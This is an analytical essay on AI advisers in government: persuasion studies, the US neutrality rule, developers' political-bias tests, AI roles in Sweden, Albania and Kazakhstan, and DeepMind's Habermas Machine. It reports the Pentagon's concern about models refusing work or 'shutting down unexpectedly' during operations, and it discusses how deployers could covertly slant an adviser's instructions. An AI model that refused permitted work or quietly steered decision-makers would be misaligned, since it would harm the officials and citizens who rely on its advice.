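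Skill at arguing is also unlikely to protect people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online participants, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts. The conversations were typed, which makes a machine's speed matter a lot, and the result leaves open how a debater would do in a council chamber. All these experiments also paired one person with one chatbot, although an AI facilitator has also shifted how people in group discussions divided charity donations.

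### The US rule on neutral models

The US government has tried to control political slant through its own purchasing. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. That December the director of the White House budget office, Russell Vought, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), told federal agencies how to apply it. Any language model they buy has to meet two principles:

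- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledges uncertainty.
- Ideological neutrality: the model is a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool. Its developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The word "intentionally" narrows the second principle considerably. A slant that a model picked up from its training text by accident can steer people as much as a planted one, but an agency would struggle to call it intentional. The exception for judgements that users can see also relies on people being able to discount a slant once they know about it. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that participants who noticed a slant discounted it, though a clear label before the conversation might work better than a suspicion formed during it.

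Vendors must give agencies an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model and its training (or of the wider system or data), user guides, and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can ask about training that affects factual accuracy, the model's standing instructions, its content filters, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government, and can request the results of the vendor's own bias tests. Under the memo, agencies should, where practicable, avoid demanding the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

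An agency can buy a model without seeing the results of a bias test, because those results are optional. The four compulsory items are mostly documents that a large developer would produce anyway. From them, a buyer would learn what the developer says it did, but rather little about how the model would advise a mayor.

Each agency judges compliance for itself, and the memo sets no common test or pass mark. It tells agencies to make the requirements contractual conditions of eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Termination is a serious threat to a vendor, but to use it an official must be able to show that an output was partisan. Writing in Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts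 only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they extend a contract.

The rule also has large exemptions. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, lists national security systems, models under a free open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for administration. The firm also notes that agencies can adjust their demands to the vendor's circumstances. A reseller, for example, may not know how the developer trained the model.

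Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on including the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The contract terms bind the vendor, but they don't stop an agency official from giving a neutral model a slanted instruction, which is how Fisher and colleagues made their slanted advisers. The rule also doesn't apply to city councils or state governments, where an adviser on local budgets would be used.

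### Developers' documents and tests

Developers also set their own rules. Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, describes how its general-access Claude models should behave and why. Under the constitution, Claude should be reticent on political questions, much like a professional who deals with the public. It should give balanced information, make the best case for different viewpoints when asked, and generally not volunteer opinions on contested issues. Businesses that build on Claude can change some of these defaults, for instance to make a debating-practice tool that argues one side.

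A buyer can read the constitution and complain if Claude departs from it, but Anthropic wrote it, interprets it and can revise it. The constitution describes balanced behaviour in more detail than Vought's memo, which has little on the subject, but only the memo gives the buyer a remedy. Neither document measures bias, so that requires separate tests.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one such test, which uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair differ only in their political side. One might ask for an essay arguing that the Republican approach to health care is better, and the other for the same essay about the Democratic approach. The model answers them separately, and a second AI model judges whether the answers show equal effort and quality, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the first model refused either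 request. If one essay has three paragraphs of evidence and the other has two vague paragraphs full of caveats, the pair fails, even if each essay would look acceptable alone.

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs. Google's and xAI's leading models at the time scored slightly higher, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89%. The main grader was a Claude model, an obvious weakness, though Anthropic also tried other graders and published the test so others could run it.

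OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead uses roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A grading model checks the answers for five faults, including dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. This can catch a chatbot that flatters whoever is asking, which a test of paired requests might miss because the chatbot would flatter both sides equally. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias. Most people's questions have nothing to do with politics, so that figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT would advise a legislator.

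Both companies test the model as they supply it, so neither result would reveal a hidden instruction that a deployer added later. A council could rerun the paired requests on its own finished system, with its own instructions and documents, and replace the national party questions with local ones, such as the case for approving an extension and the case for refusing it. That would be a better check on the adviser its councillors use than a score from the developer.

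### Can an adviser be neutral at all?

All of these instruments are based on the assumption that a model can be neutral. The mayor's budget shows why that is hard. Advice to keep last year's shares favours whoever won last year's argument. Advice to give each service a quarter treats four very different needs as equal, which is also a political opinion. An adviser that declines to comment avoids both problems but doesn't help the mayor.

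*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) argues that what counts as neutral is subjective, and that bias also gets in through the training data, the algorithms and the way people use a system. The executive order illustrates the difficulty. It gives "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of a dogma that models must not favour, but many Americans regard those policies as ordinary fairness. Vought's memo leaves out that example when it restates the principle. Supporters of the order can point to its example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, which was wrong whatever one's politics. That example supports the requirement of truth-seeking but doesn't show what a neutral position on diversity policy would be.

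*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* still argues for trying to approximate neutrality. It draws on Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and proposes eight techniques that apply to a single answer, a whole system, or all the models in use. An adviser could set out several reasonable budgets instead of one. A developer could make a system treat comparable requests alike, which is what Anthropic's test measures. People could also have access to models with different leanings, so that no single slant dominates. A panel could deliberately consult two advisers that disagree.

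The reply is partly convincing. We don't need a theory of perfect neutrality to prefer an adviser that shifts budgets by one point to one that shifts them by eight. But zero shift is the wrong target. Fisher's neutral chatbot moved both parties towards the liberal position on housing and the Lacey Act. Fisher and colleagues suggest that people without cues from their party follow whichever aspect of an unfamiliar issue is most prominent. Another possibility is that most people like a wildlife law better once they know what it does. If so, they were learning, and a developer who trained the effect away would make the model less informative in order to make it look balanced. We can't distinguish these explanations from the experiment. The truth-seeking and neutrality principles can therefore conflict, and Vought's memo includes no guidance on which one agencies should prioritize.

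### When the developer's influence counts as a security risk

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a government can treat a developer's power over its own model as a danger in itself. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the case from the court's opinion. Anthropic's contracts did not let the government use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defence secretary), ordered his department to write "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, but Anthropic refused to accept such a term. On March 3, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and the department began removing it.

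The department also had reasons beyond the contract. Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also doubted that the company would keep its software running, citing an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

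On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied defines supply chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile states and other bad actors. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case, the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, with no bad motive required. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

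Anthropic also said that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department could not keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. A commander who relies on a system has reason to worry about that, even if the developer has good motives.

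Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers subversive acts carried out by deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The case was about a model that might refuse to work, and the court did not find that Claude had biased anyone's decisions. But its reasoning could apply more widely. If training counts as manipulation whatever its purpose, a developer that made a model more cautious about recommending air strikes might also be a supply chain risk. The majority's approach resembles the idea of steering, which includes unintended effects, while the neutrality principle mainly concerns what developers intend.

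The two policies also treat a developer's ability to change its model differently. Vought's memo calls for vendors to correct models that give partisan answers, which requires that ability. The Pentagon counted it as part of the risk. The policies don't legally contradict each other, because the memo exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply the principles there where practicable. A buyer who wanted both corrections and protection from unwanted changes could test each new version before installing it and keep the old one running in the meantime. These tests would catch some unwanted refusals, but probably not a small change in how the model weighs two defensible options.

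A month earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a very different result on a parallel designation under a narrower law. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech about AI safety. The appeals court agreed that this speech was protected, but held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

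On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

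## Political leaders who consult AI: Sweden, Albania and Kazakhstan

The volunteers in Fisher's experiment divided imaginary money, but heads of government have started to use AI advisers too. Sweden's prime minister has consulted ordinary chatbots. Albania's prime minister gave an AI system the title of minister, and Kazakhstan gave one a voting seat on the board of its sovereign wealth fund. Even a short conversation with a slanted adviser can shift what people decide, so voters have reason to ask who must explain these leaders' decisions and whether anyone else can see the advice.

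### A second opinion for Sweden's prime minister

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He asked it, for example, what others had done and whether his side should think the complete opposite. According to a Guardian report quoted on Slashdot, his tools included ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat, and his colleagues also used AI in their daily work.

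The newspaper Aftonbladet accused Kristersson in an editorial of having "fallen for the oligarchs' AI psychosis". It also warned that foreign technology firms could gain influence over Swedish policy, according to TechSpot's *Swedish prime minister admits to using AI chatbots for insight*. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that chatbots reflect the views of the people who build them. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them "more as a ballpark".

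That reply deals with leaks, but Aftonbladet and Dignum were also worried about the chatbot's answers. Kristersson's first question calls for facts, which civil servants can check, while his second calls for an argument. The second is a healthy question for a leader surrounded by his own staff, but the chatbot's answer determines which objections he hears. If he planned to subsidise electricity bills and the answer listed three objections about cost but none about households that heat with wood, he would be prepared for the finance minister's objections but not for those of rural voters.

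Under Swedish constitutional law, the government answers for the policy and takes its decisions collectively. Members of parliament can question ministers, and a majority can remove the prime minister through a vote of no confidence. Parliament's Committee on the Constitution also examines how ministers handle government business. Kristersson could not defend a bad decision to parliament by blaming ChatGPT, because it holds no public office and has no duties.

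Whether the decision is fully his own, in Zeiser's sense, depends more on his habits. If he opens the chatbot before he reads his civil servants' briefing, the chatbot gives him a first opinion rather than a second, and the civil servants may be arguing against that opinion without knowing it.

### Albania's virtual minister

On September 11, 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system, as minister for public procurement. He said it would oversee public tenders and assess every bid objectively, making Albania a country where tenders are "100% free of corruption", according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). The Constitutional Court later described Diella more modestly, as a tool that processes data in procurement procedures.

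President Bajram Begaj's decrees did not appoint Diella to any post. The German broadcaster DW noted that the system had no separate entry in the official document. Article 2 of the decree appointing Rama made him responsible for "the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, in The Independent's translation. A second decree, which appointed the rest of the cabinet, repeated this arrangement. According to DW, Article 100 of the constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility.

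The opposition leader Sali Berisha asked in parliament, "Who will control Diella?", according to Channels TV. Formally, Rama did, and he relied on this on September 18 to let the avatar address parliament during his own speaking time. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reported his justification that the decree made the system part of his responsibilities. DW quoted a line from the avatar's speech, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional". Albania's constitution obliges cabinet members to answer deputies' questions within three weeks, and for questions about Diella that duty can only fall on Rama.

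Rama's responsibility for the system as a whole would not help much with a single contract. He could tell parliament why he wanted the system, but probably not why a particular firm lost a tender. If a road-building firm lost because Diella gave its bid a low score, it would complain about the public body that awarded the contract. An official there would have to defend the award, but may know as little about the score as Susan the recruiter knows about the weights in her software.

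The title of minister can also make officials less willing to use their own judgement. An expert quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* criticised the idea that "the machine is perfect" and that nobody can go against its decisions. Overruling an ordinary spreadsheet is part of an official's job, but if she overrules a minister that the prime minister has advertised as incorruptible, colleagues may suspect that she was bribed. She therefore has a strong personal reason to accept the score, even though she remains just as responsible in law.

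### What the Constitutional Court decided

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and had given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or law. On October 8, 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority, but it also set out the principle that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible or accountable for them. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) printed the court's full statement.

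The court considered three grounds for reviewing the decrees and found that none applied. It can review normative acts, meaning general rules, but these passages concerned one named person, the prime minister. It can settle disputes over powers between branches of the state, but the deputies were not a party to such a dispute, and nobody had directly infringed their own powers. It can also check whether an office-holder is eligible for office, but it found no office-holder to check, whatever words the decrees used.

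The full reasons followed on November 9. The majority wrote that Diella is a computer program without legal capacity or rights, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. They also wrote that it isn't a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility for its acts. Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën* (2026) adds that the court found that the prime minister had the power to set up the platform and that the platform performs no public functions.

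The deputies lost the case, but the court accepted much of their argument, agreeing that "minister" is only a name here. The result is still awkward because the court could not annul a title that has no legal effect, so the government can go on using it in public.

The court also did not examine how officials treat Diella's output. Legally, a tool cannot hold public power, but if officials award every contract to the top-scoring bidder, the scoring determines who gets the money. The court's principle may therefore help the losing road-builder more than it helped the deputies, because the firm could argue that the public body had unlawfully let a program replace its own judgement. To win, the firm would need evidence of how the officials reached their decision.

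### The agency behind Diella

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors are investigating AKSHI's former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj. Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that they suspect officials wrote the criteria for several high-value tenders to favour particular companies, and that they are also looking into activity within a structured criminal group. Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reports that a court replaced her house arrest with a duty to report. She appeared before the prosecutors again on October 12, 2026. She has not been convicted, and the suspicions concern the agency's tenders rather than Diella's output.

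Even so, the suspected method reveals a weakness in Rama's promise. Officials write a tender's criteria before any company bids. If they require, say, five earlier contracts of a kind that only one company has held, a scoring system that applies the criteria correctly will choose that company every time. It might even make the result look less corrupt. To prevent this kind of corruption, somebody has to examine the criteria and the people who wrote them.

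Diella's face has led to a separate lawsuit. The actor Anila Bisha says she agreed to lend her image only to a digital assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services platform, Tirana Times reported. She is seeking €1 million in damages from defendants including the cabinet, AKSHI and Rama, according to DW. Diella is a program with no legal capacity, so Bisha could not sue it.

### A vote on a Kazakh board

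Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds the state's stakes in many of the country's largest companies. On October 2, 2025, it presented an AI system called SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as a "digital independent member" of its board, with voting rights. SKAI analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025). It runs on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chaired SKAI's first board meeting, which reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

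Later documents describe SKAI differently. A 2026 draft listing document on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's disclosure site, calls it an "additional member on a pilot basis" appointed by the sole shareholder. In May 2026 Kazakhstan's stock exchange, KASE, announced in *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* that the board "consists of eight people". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page lists seven people and SKAI, so KASE seems to have counted the software as a person.

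Kazakhstan's 2003 law on joint-stock companies reserves board seats for natural persons, which suggests that SKAI's vote is not equal to the others. Samruk-Kazyna also operates under its own special law, and a lawyer would have to find an exception there before treating the votes as equal. The words "on a pilot basis" don't settle whether they are equal.

The question would matter most in a close vote. The listing document describes a board of six people plus SKAI. Suppose the six split three to three over buying a power plant and SKAI's vote carries the purchase. If that vote is valid, software has decided the purchase. If it isn't, the motion failed unless the chair has a casting vote, and the seller may end up in court. With seven people on the board, SKAI can no longer break a tie when everyone attends, but it can turn a four-to-three majority into a tie.

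Under the company law, directors must act in good faith in the interests of the company and its shareholders. They can be liable for losses they cause, unless they voted against the decision. If the plant loses a lot of money, the three people who voted for the purchase would face the claim alone, even though it wouldn't have passed without SKAI's vote. SKAI has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose, so counting it as a fourth supporter would not reduce what the other three owe.

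SKAI's advice could help those three more than its vote could. A director accused of carelessness will want to show that she informed herself properly, and an analysis of eighteen years of board decisions sounds thorough. A court should ask whether she had good reason to trust SKAI on power plants, and whether she read anything else. If judges accepted the analysis without asking these questions, directors could escape some of their responsibility without any change in the law.

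"Independent" is a doubtful description too. Independent directors are supposed to supervise managers without depending on them. But in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes*, the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, reported that the fund itself is developing SKAI. The fund uses the same name for its wider corporate AI system. The managers therefore control the software that helps supervise them. They could change its data or instructions between meetings, and the other directors might not notice.

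On December 1, 2026 Tokayev called the fund a symbol of large-scale corruption and said the corruption had also existed under its earlier heads, according to Forbes.kz's *Токаев* (2026). SKAI judges proposals against the board's decisions since 2008, so it could treat the habits of those years as normal. Tokayev ordered a review of the management's work by March 31, 2027 and told the fund to make more use of AI, as Ак Жайык's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева* reported. These orders are consistent only if the review also covers what SKAI has learned from the managers under review.

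Shareholders would normally demand that the board explain the purchase. But the state is the fund's only shareholder, and Bektenov both chairs the board and leads the government, so he would largely be on both sides of that exchange. Tokayev's criticism in December shows that the president is the one who can hold the fund's leaders to account. He is hardly a neutral outsider, since the fund unveiled SKAI to him in person.

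### Can anyone obtain the advice?

Sweden has one of the world's oldest laws on access to government records. Anyone may ask for an official document, including an electronic one, if a public authority holds it and either received it or drew it up. The law usually doesn't cover drafts and working notes unless the authority archives them. Kristersson's chats could easily count as working notes, and a chat on a private or party account would be even harder to obtain. By contrast, when the government formally consults its agencies on a proposal, their replies go on file, where journalists can read and dispute them.

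The Committee on the Constitution has stronger powers and can demand the government documents it needs for an inquiry, but it would first have to know that a chat existed. Critics could ask about Kristersson's use of chatbots only because he volunteered it in an interview.

In 2025 New Scientist used a British freedom of information request to obtain ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. The answers were mostly harmless, and the disclosure let readers judge that for themselves.

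In Albania, the road-builder could use a 2014 law on the right to information to ask for records of how Diella scored its bid. Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, the records of a tool that the state uses should count as the state's records. Rivals' commercial secrets might justify some deletions. But the right is of little use unless AKSHI stores each bid's data, its score and the version of the system that produced the score.

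Kazakhstan's access law covers state-owned companies, but they can withhold commercial secrets, and a sovereign wealth fund has many. Board minutes might show how SKAI voted but not why. For the power plant, an investigator would also need the question the directors put to SKAI, the documents it used, its full answer, and each director's reasons for agreeing or disagreeing.

If every chat is kept, a prime minister who expects to see his questions in the newspaper may stop asking AI whether he is wrong, or may ask on his own phone. Sweden's exemption for working notes protects such half-formed thinking. One compromise would be to save any chat that bears on a pending government decision and let the Committee on the Constitution read it in confidence. Its members could then check whether the AI's advice to the prime minister kept leaning the same way.

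## The Habermas Machine: a mediator that drafts a group's common position

An AI mediator is harder to ignore than a chatbot giving a prime minister a second opinion, because the text it drafts may become the group's official position. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, a research system from Google DeepMind that writes a joint statement for people who disagree about a political question. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They read him as proposing that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Political theorists have since disputed that reading and questioned whether the people who used the system were deliberating at all.

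### From private opinions to a shared text

The participants never talk to each other. The system works like a human mediator who sees each person in a separate room and then proposes something they might all accept, a method called caucus mediation. In the study, groups of about five people usually discussed three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each question took six steps:

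1. Each person privately writes a short opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate statements from the opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, and a simulated election picks one. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four winners.
4. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and a real election picks one.
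5. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.
6. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

Both models are tuned versions of Chinchilla, an old DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on how earlier participants had ranked statements. The second model scores each statement for each person. The researchers trained it using the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers statement s to statement t is 1/(1 + e^−(r_s − r_t)), where r_s and r_t are the statements' scores for that person. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%.

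Four runs of 16 drafts each produce 64 drafts, far more than anyone would read in a quarter of an hour, and the system discards 60 of them based on predicted votes. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the system infers participants' preferences instead of asking for them. In a group of five, one wrong prediction can reverse a three-to-two majority. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues credit this simulated election with most of the approval that the statements received.

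### What the 2024 study found

The study involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited online. To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random as mediator. These mediators got instructions and a bonus for every statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The system's statements were longer, and people tended to like longer statements, but participants still agreed with the system's statements more after the researchers controlled for length.

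A separate panel of 155 people found the system's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. So the system was somewhat better than amateurs at writing statements people liked, but the study didn't test it against experienced mediators.

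It also left groups less divided. The researchers subtracted the percentage of members on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five three-to-two groups. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

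For comparison, another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, and their groups didn't become less divided. Mediation therefore had an effect that reading other people's opinions did not. That effect counts as steering, although the researchers had trained the system to write statements that people would endorse, not to change their minds. Human mediators seem to have had a similar effect in the rounds where the group preferred their statement, so the cause may be the method of mediation and not the AI. None of the groups held an ordinary conversation, so the study doesn't show whether five people talking for an hour would have done better.

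Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the system ignored minorities. They used a language model to place every opinion and group statement on a line from "no" to "yes", and estimated how much the minority's opinions had influenced the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because dissenters used their critiques to object. Participants' views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

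Those weights are good evidence that the system doesn't simply favour the majority, but they only measure how far a text leans towards yes or no. Suppose a teacher opposes votes at 16 because she thinks parents would pressure her pupils. The revised statement could lean further towards "no" and still leave out her reason, as the planning summary left out the neighbour's illness. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) suggests a more direct test, which is to remove one person's contribution, generate the passage again and see what changes.

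For a more realistic trial, the researchers recruited 200 people, demographically representative of the UK, through the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit with experience of running citizens' assemblies. In April and May 2023 the participants discussed nine questions over three weekly online sessions. The table shows the five questions on which opinion shifted noticeably.

| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
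|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is weaker for the last three. Views on Brexit didn't move at all.

The 12-point shift on asylum could reflect bias in the model, so the researchers checked whether groups moved towards "yes" more often when their statements leaned that way. They found no significant relationship and take this as evidence against bias. However, the estimate was positive, so a small effect remains possible. The test would also miss bias in the statements' choice of arguments, which is where the slanted budget advisers in Fisher's experiment differed from each other. Unlike most real assemblies, this one heard no experts, so the participants had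 little to go on besides their own opinions and the system's text.

### Three votes to two

The system has to turn five rankings into one winner, and the result can depend on how it counts them. Suppose a group is discussing whether to close a high street to cars. Statement A supports closing it every day, B at weekends, and C at weekends in summer. Three people rank the statements A, B, C, and the other two, who are shopkeepers, rank them B, C, A.

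One way to count is to compare the statements in pairs. A beats B by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so A wins. Another way is to give two points for first place, one for second and none for last.

| Statement | Points from the three | Points from the shopkeepers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every day | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B: weekends | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| C: summer weekends | 0 | 2 | 2 |

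Now B wins. Choosing A gives most people their favourite but gives the shopkeepers the result they like least, while choosing B gives nobody their last choice but overrides the three people who prefer A to B. Both counts are correct, so the choice between them depends on whether it matters more to satisfy a majority or to avoid a result that some members strongly oppose.

The Habermas Machine would choose A. In both the simulated and the real election it uses the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other in pairwise comparisons, if there is one. If the pairwise results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories. Schulze (2019), in *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method*, says a good method should minimise the number of "overruled" voters. By that standard A is the better choice, because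 it overrules two people and B would overrule three. But this count doesn't measure how much the two shopkeepers mind.

DeepMind's researchers used the method for a different reason. Under it, near-copies of a statement can't split the vote. In the high street example, C is nearly a copy of B, and all five people rank the two next to each other. Without C, A would have won the points count too, by three to two. B won it only because the model happened to draft a second statement about weekends. A language model can produce any number of such variants, so a points system would strongly favour whatever the model tends to repeat.

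Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, think the Schulze method is unsuitable because it is "inherently majoritarian". They also point out that the 2024 study found minority influence only on average, which doesn't protect the minority in any particular group. In their example, a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it.

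Their alternative gives each set of participants a veto in proportion to its size. Two people out of five are 40% of the group, so they can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the available statements to it. The two shopkeepers prefer B and C to A, which is two statements out of three, or 67%, so they can block A. All five people prefer B to C, so together they can block C. That leaves B, which the three people who prefer A to B can't block because they would need to prefer more than 40% of the statements to it, and A is only 33%.

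I would expect the shopkeepers to like this rule, but it has the same weakness as the points count.

Without C, they would prefer only one of two statements to A, and 50% isn't enough to block A. Chooi and colleagues accept that participants would have to find the model's range of drafts broadly acceptable. Their experiments also used preferences that ChatGPT simulated, so nobody yet knows how real groups would react to the veto.

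### Who decided what

DeepMind's researchers chose agreement as the goal when they trained the system to maximise endorsement, and they also chose the Schulze method. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that they had settled whether consensus is democracy's purpose "before anyone logged on", and then counted convergence as success. The objection is fair about the drop in division, but it applies less to the comparison with human mediators, who were trying to do the same job.

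The researchers wrote 175 example questions, the language model Chinchilla generated 10,000 more, and vetting reduced these to about 5,500, partly by removing questions likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that this process took control of the agenda away from the participants. One example asked whether it would be good to "further increase" corporation tax, which suggests that the tax has already gone up. He also notices a question about horoscopes and suggests that one about regulating large technology companies would have been just as suitable. But he concedes that the system could work equally well on questions that participants choose. In a real assembly, the organiser would be responsible for the question, regardless of who built the mediator.

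The participants' final vote shows that they preferred one text to another. Anyone who disliked both could say so only in the separate ratings of each statement. By voting, participants didn't endorse the question, the goal of agreement or the counting rule, and they couldn't endorse the removal of 60 drafts that none of them had read.

Suppose the high street group sends statement A to the council, and a reporter asks why it doesn't mention deliveries. The participants can defend their own opinions and explain their rankings of A, but only someone with the system's records could find out whether an earlier draft covered deliveries and lost in the simulated election. The participants are therefore answerable for approving the text but not for much of the process that produced it. If the council had bought the system without asking how it counts votes, the council would deserve some of the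 blame for a statement that misrepresented the shopkeepers.

It is also unclear what people mean when they endorse a statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that some may do so because they think it reflects a fair process, even if they don't fully agree with it. Yet the study measured endorsement by asking whether people personally agreed. A council that receives a statement needs to know whether participants all want what it proposes or think it describes their disagreement fairly, because these justify very different decisions.

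### Is it deliberation?

Palomo Hernández makes the more basic objection that the participants never exchange reasons, so they don't have to answer each other's arguments and have no chance to discover what they want by arguing. In his view, any change of mind comes from a calculation of what people will find acceptable, and such a process isn't deliberative even if everyone likes the result.

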